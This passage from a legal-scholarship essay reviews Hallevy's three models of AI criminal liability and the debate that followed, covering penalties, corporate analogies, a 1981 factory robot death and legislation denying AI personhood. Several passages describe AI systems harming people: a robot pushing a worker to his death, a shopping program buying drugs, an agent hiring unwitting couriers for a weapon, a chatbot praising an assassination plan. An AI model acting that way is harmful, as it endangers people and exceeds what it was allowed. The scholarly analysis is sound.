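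Asaro's doubt applies most clearly to the suspended sentence. Hallevy says this sentence is meant to deter an offender with the threat of prison, and that it works identically for an AI entity because it exists only in the records. But a record cannot deter an offender that does not know or care about it. Community service has a similar problem. It takes up a human offender's free time, but a factory robot would just be doing its usual work for somebody else.

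Deleting an AI system or taking it out of use for a period at least stops it from causing more harm, provided the court can identify it. Deleting one copy of a program has little effect if thousands of other copies are running. Authorities can also take a dangerous machine out of service under product-safety law, without a trial.

Abbott and Sarch consider whether such measures would count as punishment. They use a definition from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, which requires pain or other consequences "normally considered unpleasant". Some prisoners welcome their sentences, as the Norwegian mass murderer Anders Breivik did, and we still say the state punished them. So perhaps shutting down or destroying a machine counts as punishment if people would normally dislike such treatment.

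Abbott and Sarch also suggest that, to count as punishment, a penalty need only damage an entity's interests. The philosopher Philippa Foot thought that things could be good or bad for a plant because of how it grows and reproduces, and a machine with functions might have interests in the same limited sense. Joel Feinberg disagreed, believing that interests require desires and at least some awareness. If Feinberg was right, Abbott and Sarch say, a court might still convict a machine without punishing it.

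They expect any deterrent effect to work mainly on people. Destroying an AI system deprives its owner of income, which gives developers and owners a reason to build and use safer ones. Punishment might also satisfy victims, as the law professor Christina Mulligan has argued. But an owner may have done nothing wrong, and Mulligan worries about the loss of a robot that is unique or very expensive compared with the harm it caused. Hallevy's fine also affects the owner when a machine pays it in labour, because the owner loses the benefit of that work.

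### The comparison with corporations

Hallevy finishes with the history of corporate crime. He writes that modern companies had existed since the fourteenth century, but for centuries lawyers followed a maxim inspired by Roman law that a corporation cannot commit a crime. In 1635 an English court imposed criminal liability on a corporation in the *Langforth Bridge* case. Courts then developed ways to attribute both elements of an offence to companies and to adapt the penalties. He considers the result a success and sees "no substantive legal difference" between corporations and AI entities.

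The 1635 case is a modest precedent for a machine with criminal intent. It concerned the repair of a bridge, and most of the later cases Hallevy lists with it involved local inhabitants or town authorities. A court could convict for neglecting a bridge or road if it found a duty and a failure to carry it out, and it had little need to examine anyone's state of mind. Convictions for offences of intent came much later. In 1909 the US Supreme Court upheld a railway company's conviction for giving illegal rebates. The Court treated the knowledge and intentions of the company's agents as the company's own.

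That method requires a person whose mental state a court can attribute to the entity. Abbott and Sarch observe that a corporation consists of the humans who act for it, whereas an AI system may have no identifiable person behind it. Where there is such a person, prosecutors can usually charge them directly, so the method is available mainly in cases where the direct liability model adds little.

Hu uses the corporate comparison differently. On some theories, a corporation's internal decision-making structure lets it act for reasons of its own. Hu argues that a robot's moral algorithms perform a similar function, so an act that follows from them is intentional. She concludes that if we have reason to treat corporations as moral agents, we have reason to treat sophisticated robots the same way. Her argument does not rely on attributing a person's mental state to the robot, but the people who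 apply a corporation's procedures can understand them and refuse to follow them. The comparison works only if an algorithm can replace those people as well as the procedures.

### Combining the three models

Hallevy argues that courts can apply the three models together, and that an AI entity's liability adds to the programmer's or user's liability without replacing it. In his bank robbery example, the programmer could not escape conviction by blaming the robot, even if the robot was guilty of murder.

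The machine's liability does not depend on a human's either. If one AI entity programs another to commit a crime, and the second is an innocent agent, the first is liable under a combination of the perpetration-via-another and direct liability models. When an AI entity plans one offence and a human accomplice commits a different one, Hallevy combines direct liability with the natural-probable-consequence model. Humans and machines could also be joint offenders, or one could help or incite the other. He believes combining the models would make it much harder for anyone to escape liability. Under California's murder law, however, counting the robot as an offender could help the programmer.

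The direct liability model matters most when no human is guilty. Abbott and Sarch call these situations Hard AI Crimes and start from an art project. Random Darknet Shopper, a program with $100 in bitcoin a week to spend in an online marketplace, bought Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport. Swiss police seized the program and its purchases, then returned everything except the Ecstasy. Abbott and Sarch imagine a variation in which a program buys necessities for student rooms, gradually learns to interpret "necessities" more broadly, and orders Ecstasy in a way its developers could not reasonably have foreseen.

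One might still search the developers' work for a small mistake, but Abbott and Sarch warn that a legal system would become very intrusive if it made every lapse of attention a crime so that it could always find a guilty human. This is their best argument for treating the machine as an offender. They still reject the idea because it would require radical legal changes, could harm innocent owners, and might encourage the belief that AI systems have rights. Compensation through civil liability would bring much the same benefits with less disruption. Their conclusion is convincing for the student-room program, since a fine or a recall could deal with the harm without anyone having to decide whether the software was morally at fault.

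### The 1981 death under the three models

Hallevy begins by asking who will be held liable for the factory killing. In his version, the robot deliberately pushed the worker into a neighbouring machine to remove a supposed threat.

The perpetration-via-another model does not apply to that version, because nobody programmed or ordered the robot to kill. The natural-probable-consequence model might apply, because a programmer who let a robot remove threats to its mission, with no rule against harming people, made the same mistake as the programmer of the autopilot. Japan punishes negligence at work that causes death, so a prosecutor would have a suitable offence. Hallevy's harsher rule for programmers with criminal plans would not apply, because nobody planned another crime.

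Under the direct liability model, the robot's push and the worker's death are the actus reus. The mental element is less certain than Hallevy implies by calling the killing "cold-blooded". The robot aimed to remove a threat, but murder with specific intent requires an aim to kill a person. A prosecutor would have to show that the robot recognised the obstacle as a living person and pushed him into the neighbouring machine because it would kill him. If the robot knew he would die but did not aim to kill him, a lesser form of homicide might apply. The robot could not plead self-defence, because the perceived threat was to production rather than to life. Its lawyer could, however, argue that the false identification was a malfunction and raise the insanity question that Hallevy leaves open. If the robot were convicted, the court could order the deletion of the robot's software.

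The result is quite different in Weng, Chen and Sun's version, where Urada had an accident after entering a restricted zone. Again, nobody used the robot to commit a crime. A prosecutor could look for negligence by the people who designed the robot or ran the plant, and would ask whether they should have expected a worker to enter the zone while the robot was switched on. Urada's mistake would make the case harder, though a safety system should allow for workers' mistakes.

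A case against the robot would fail for lack of knowledge or intent, as it would against the spider. Negligence would not support the case either, because Hallevy never explains which risks a reasonable machine should notice. Any criminal liability would fall on people.

Hallevy never returns to the incident to answer his opening question of who was liable. In his conclusion he writes that AI entities already commit crimes or serve as the means of committing them. The footnote cites page 273 of Weng, Chen and Sun, where they describe Urada's accident.

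## How the article has been used since 2010

In her doctoral thesis for the universities of Florence and Maastricht, *Criminal Behavior and Accountability of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Giannini calls Hallevy the predecessor of almost all discussions of AI and criminal liability. The thesis surveys that literature in English, Italian and German. Hallevy was early, but other writers had asked long before him whether machines could be legal wrongdoers.

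In 1981 the political scientist Sam Lehman-Wilzig published *Frankenstein Unbound* in the journal Futures. He considered the legal categories that might fit an intelligent machine, including dangerous animals, slaves, children and agents. In *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (1992), the American law professor Lawrence Solum asked whether an AI could serve as a trustee or claim constitutional rights. Daniel Dennett's essay *When Hal Kills, Who's to Blame?* followed in 1997.

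In *Can Androids Plead Automatism?*, a 2015 review of *When Robots Kill*, Rachel Charney writes that the issues were old but that Hallevy was the first to set out how existing criminal law could apply to AI. Giannini makes the same claim but cites Charney for it, so it is not independent support. The claim is plausible, because Lehman-Wilzig and Solum asked what kind of legal being a machine might be, while Hallevy worked out whom each familiar criminal law doctrine would make liable.

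Hallevy's early start also helped. He had been publishing on AI and criminal law for nine years by 2019, and Giannini writes that the academic debate on the subject has thrived since then.

### Hallevy's later versions

In *I, Robot- I, Criminal*, a companion article from the same year, Hallevy asks whether society can impose criminal liability on robots. Its abstract repeats the comparison with screwdrivers, cars and telephones, but uses the term "robots" where the Akron article uses "AI entities".

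Hallevy's *When Robots Kill* (2013) was meant for general readers as well as lawyers. It dealt only with physical robots that commit homicide themselves, and left out liability that derives from another offender's crime. His later book, *Liability for Crimes Involving Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2015), covers software as well as robots, every type of offence, and machines as perpetrators, accomplices or instruments.

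It also covers the mind of a machine in more detail. As Giannini explains, Hallevy now divides awareness into two steps, taking in facts through the senses and then forming a general picture that the system can use. His example is a robot guard that detects a movement, asks who is there, and checks the answer against its memory. A human guard does much the same but may fall asleep, so Hallevy thinks the machine passes the test for awareness more easily.

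To establish intent, he relies on a presumption about human offenders. If people knowingly act while foreseeing a result as very probable, a court can presume that they intended it. A machine that calculates that probability and acts on it would then have intent too. This makes the direct liability model easier to apply, but it also covers machines that only predict harm. If a hospital program calculated that a patient would very probably die waiting and still put him last in the queue, a court would presume that it intended his death, though few people would say that of a doctor who made the same choice.

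The book fills a gap in the 2010 article, which gives no test for a negligent machine. With help from a computer scientist, a court would ask three questions:

- Was the system unaware of the relevant fact?
- Is it generally capable of awareness?
- Could a reasonable person have been aware of the fact?

Because the system is compared with a person, it might be negligent for missing something obvious to any human, even if similar machines usually miss it.

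Hallevy's view of punishment changed as well. In his 2015 book, he argued that retribution and deterrence are useless against a machine, though they may still work on the people involved in the offence. That leaves rehabilitation, in which further machine learning improves the system's decisions, and incapacitation for systems that cannot improve. He still included suspended sentences among the penalties for machines, although he had explained them in 2010 as a deterrent.

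Hallevy's three models hardly changed after 2015. *The Basic Models of Criminal Liability of AI Systems and Outer Circles* (Hallevy, 2019) restates them in 16 pages. He presented a paper with the same title at a conference organised by a University of Lisbon research centre, and it appeared as a book chapter in 2024 with almost the same abstract.

Apart from Hallevy's own books, the chapter's reference list includes nothing later than 2009. It omits later work on the subject by Gless and colleagues, Hu, and Abbott and Sarch. Hallevy still cites *People v. Prettyman*, *State v. Linscott* and *United States v. Greer*, along with page 312 of the Model Penal Code, although California's restrictions on the doctrine in murder cases had by then been in force for five years.

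Hallevy mentions Chinese and Turkish translations of his articles. In August 2025 a law journal at Sofia University published what appears to be a Bulgarian version of his 2010 article, with the same title and three models. SSRN, an online repository for research papers, had counted 1,947 downloads of Hallevy's 2019 paper by June 2026. This figure shows some continuing interest in the models but does not measure citations or agreement.

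### Proposal or warning

In the preface to the 2015 book, Hallevy says he wanted his first articles to open an academic discussion. He writes that perhaps the law should not impose criminal liability on machines, but that unless its basic definitions change, "this odd and weird consequence is inevitable". He repeats the point at the end of the preface, adding "at least yet" to the suggestion that machines should be exempt.

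Read this way, the direct liability model is a warning that legislators who don't want machines found guilty of crimes will have to change the legal definitions. Someone could accept the whole argument and still oppose putting a robot on trial.

The 2010 article, however, is better understood as a proposal that Hallevy later softened than as a warning. In its abstract, he promises "a legal solution" and says he will "propose and introduce" three models. He then adapts five penalties to machines and presents the history of corporate criminal liability as a success. He also works out how a surgical robot should serve a prison sentence, which he would have had little reason to do if he thought the result absurd.

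The warning also depends on his premise that two elements are enough for criminal liability. If Gless and colleagues are right that liability requires a capacity for moral judgement, machines will be exempt even if legislators leave the definitions unchanged. Criminal statutes also generally apply to persons, which includes companies but not software, so a prosecutor would have to show that the statute covers software before trying to prove the mental element.

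### How other scholars use the models

Some writers treat the models as a ready-made classification. *Criminal Liability Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an article by a third-year law student in Mumbai, has a section headed "Hallevy Models" and reports that Hallevy "has identified" three. The list is convenient because it distinguishes between people who plan a crime, people who fail to foresee one, and the machine itself. The word "identified" suggests that all three models are already part of the law, but direct liability for machines is Hallevy's own idea.

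Ogunnoiki and Oraegbunam (2022) seem to reject Hallevy's models but accept much of them. Most of their article, *A Critique of Gabriel Hallevy's Models of Criminal Liability*, restates his argument, including the factory story. Their main objection uses an invented Nigerian company with 2,000 programmers that designs a self-driving car called Heaven's Grace. The company hires a cheap manufacturer with a record of ignoring safety to build the hardware, and the car kills a widow. Ogunnoiki and Oraegbunam point out that it would be very hard to trace each line of code to a programmer, and that none of the three models covers the manufacturer.

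Kim's *Artificial intelligence and crime* (2017), a student paper from New Zealand that finds existing criminal law a bad fit for AI, makes the same objection in nearly the same words. It is a fair criticism of the 2010 article, which names only programmers and users. In the 2015 preface, Hallevy adds manufacturers to those who might be liable. A prosecutor could in any case charge a careless manufacturer under ordinary negligence law, without using any of his models.

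Ogunnoiki and Oraegbunam conclude that Hallevy's models are a good starting point but that the criminal law needs review before anyone can apply them. They also write that the law already has the means to treat AI entities as active participants in criminal justice, provided that those entities have self-awareness and free will.

In *AI and the Criminal Law*, the American lawyer Norm Pattis is much ruder, but mostly about the writing. He finds the 2015 book so confusing that he wonders whether an inferior machine-learning program composed it, and he blames the publisher for not editing it. He also complains that the many footnotes to cases don't clarify the arguments. Pattis says only that Hallevy may be right that existing criminal law can cover computers. He recommends the book anyway because he knows of no other systematic overview.

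Giannini divides the debate into "expansionists", "moderates" and "skeptics", and places Hallevy among the expansionists, along with Hu and Mulligan. She describes expansionists as wanting a radical change in the elements of criminal liability, direct punishment of AI systems, or both. She classes Abbott and Sarch as moderates, and Asaro and Gless et al. as skeptics.

Hallevy belongs with the expansionists because of his direct liability model. He fits only half of the definition, since he argues that the elements of liability can stay as they are. His other two models put liability on people and would not distinguish him from many skeptics. The label is useful for mapping the debate, but a reader who knows Hallevy only through it could miss these two models.

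The expansionists also disagree among themselves. According to Giannini, Hu objects that Hallevy never describes in detail which robots should be liable or explains why criminal law is the right tool. Charney made a similar criticism of Hallevy's 2013 book, which reserves liability for "strong AI" without defining the term outright. Charney also thought the machines of the time did not meet Hallevy's standard for awareness and will.

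### AI agents and international crimes

In Hallevy's first model, a person uses a machine as an innocent agent. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, considers the reverse, in which an AI agent (a system that pursues goals with limited human supervision) hires people through online job platforms and they unknowingly help commit a crime. On one such platform, RentAHuman, an agent advertised for someone to meet its user at the door of a Barcelona club with a cold Pepsi. A similar advertisement could ask someone to deliver a parcel without revealing that it contained a weapon.

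Hallevy's combination of perpetration-via-another and direct liability would make the AI agent the offender. Krook rules this out because an AI has no legal personhood, it is hard to attribute intent to it, and a particular agent is hard to trace. He would rather extend the liability of people:

- Users and hired workers would be strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge, and users who knowingly bypassed an AI's safety guardrails would commit an offence.
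- Developers would face corporate liability, and strict liability for AI agents that endanger society as a whole.

Strict liability avoids the problem of foreseeing what an agent will do, but it could be harsh on the person who delivers the parcel. Under the existing English rule that Krook describes, accomplices must at least know the essential facts of the crime.

*Operational Agency* (2026) also keeps liability with people. It proposes using an AI system's operational characteristics as evidence of human fault. A court might still ask, as Hallevy does, what information a system had and what its goal was, but it would use the answers to help decide whether a developer or user was to blame.

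Coco (2026) examines war crimes and other atrocities in *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*. He cites Hallevy's 2015 book when discussing scholars who think AI systems might eventually be held responsible for their own actions. He writes that this view is contrary to the dominant position in international law, which he shares. An international group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons has likewise advised that accountability cannot be transferred to machines.

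In one of Coco's scenarios, a state official secretly corrupts the data behind an enemy's targeting system so that it mistakes hospitals and shelters for military targets. The enemy's forces use the system without knowing this, and it attacks civilian areas. Under Hallevy's first model, the AI would be the innocent agent. The Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, refers to committing a crime through another *person*, so the deceived soldiers would fit that role better than the software. A court could also find that the official committed the crime directly, using the targeting system as a weapon.

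### Courts, law reform and legislation

No court is known to have adopted the direct liability model or convicted an AI system of a crime. No known judgment, statute or official law-reform report relies on Hallevy's article.

Jaswant Singh Chail told a chatbot on the Replika app that he planned to assassinate the Queen, and it replied that this was "very wise". He was later arrested with a crossbow in the grounds of a royal residence. Krook reports that the judge who sentenced him in England in 2023 found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason for the crime, but did not decide whether the chatbot was culpable. Krook thinks a human who said the same things would probably have been guilty as an accessory.

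Sabine Gless, one of the skeptics in Giannini's survey, has since co-written *Discussion Paper on Criminal Liability Related to AI systems* for a Council of Europe committee that was due to draft a legal instrument on the subject by the end of 2025. Gless and Peralta Gutiérrez (2024) describe today's AI systems as "not suitable recipients of criminal punishment" and see no present need to give them legal personality. They think existing law may be sufficient where someone deliberately uses AI to commit murder or theft, and Hallevy's first model leads to much the same result. The paper does not represent the Council's official position.

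The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, has left the matter open. Its *Artificial Intelligence and the Law* introduces a discussion paper that contains no proposals for reform. According to Legal Futures' *Law Commission raises "radical" option of granting AI legal personality*, the discussion paper mentions legal personality for AI as a possibility that may become more relevant as the technology advances, and adds that there would have to be some way to sanction an AI system that committed an offence. Hallevy's adapted penalties are an attempt to provide such sanctions.

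Several American states have moved in the opposite direction. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) counts at least nine state legislatures that have introduced or enacted laws denying AI systems consciousness, legal personhood or moral status. Idaho enacted one in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, and Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a bill 94 to 2 in March 2026. AI Law Wiki's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026) reports that Tennessee's governor signed another bill, although The Regulatory Review listed it as pending in June.

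A law that denies AI legal personhood makes it very difficult to prosecute a machine, whatever its mental state. Such a law is close to the change in definitions that Hallevy calls for in his 2015 preface, but the legislators seem to have had broader concerns than criminal law. Idaho's statute also denies personhood to animals and inanimate objects, according to *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, and Utah's denies it to the weather. Tammy Nichols, then a member of Idaho's House of Representatives, explained that she did not want children to be "inferior to artificial intelligences".
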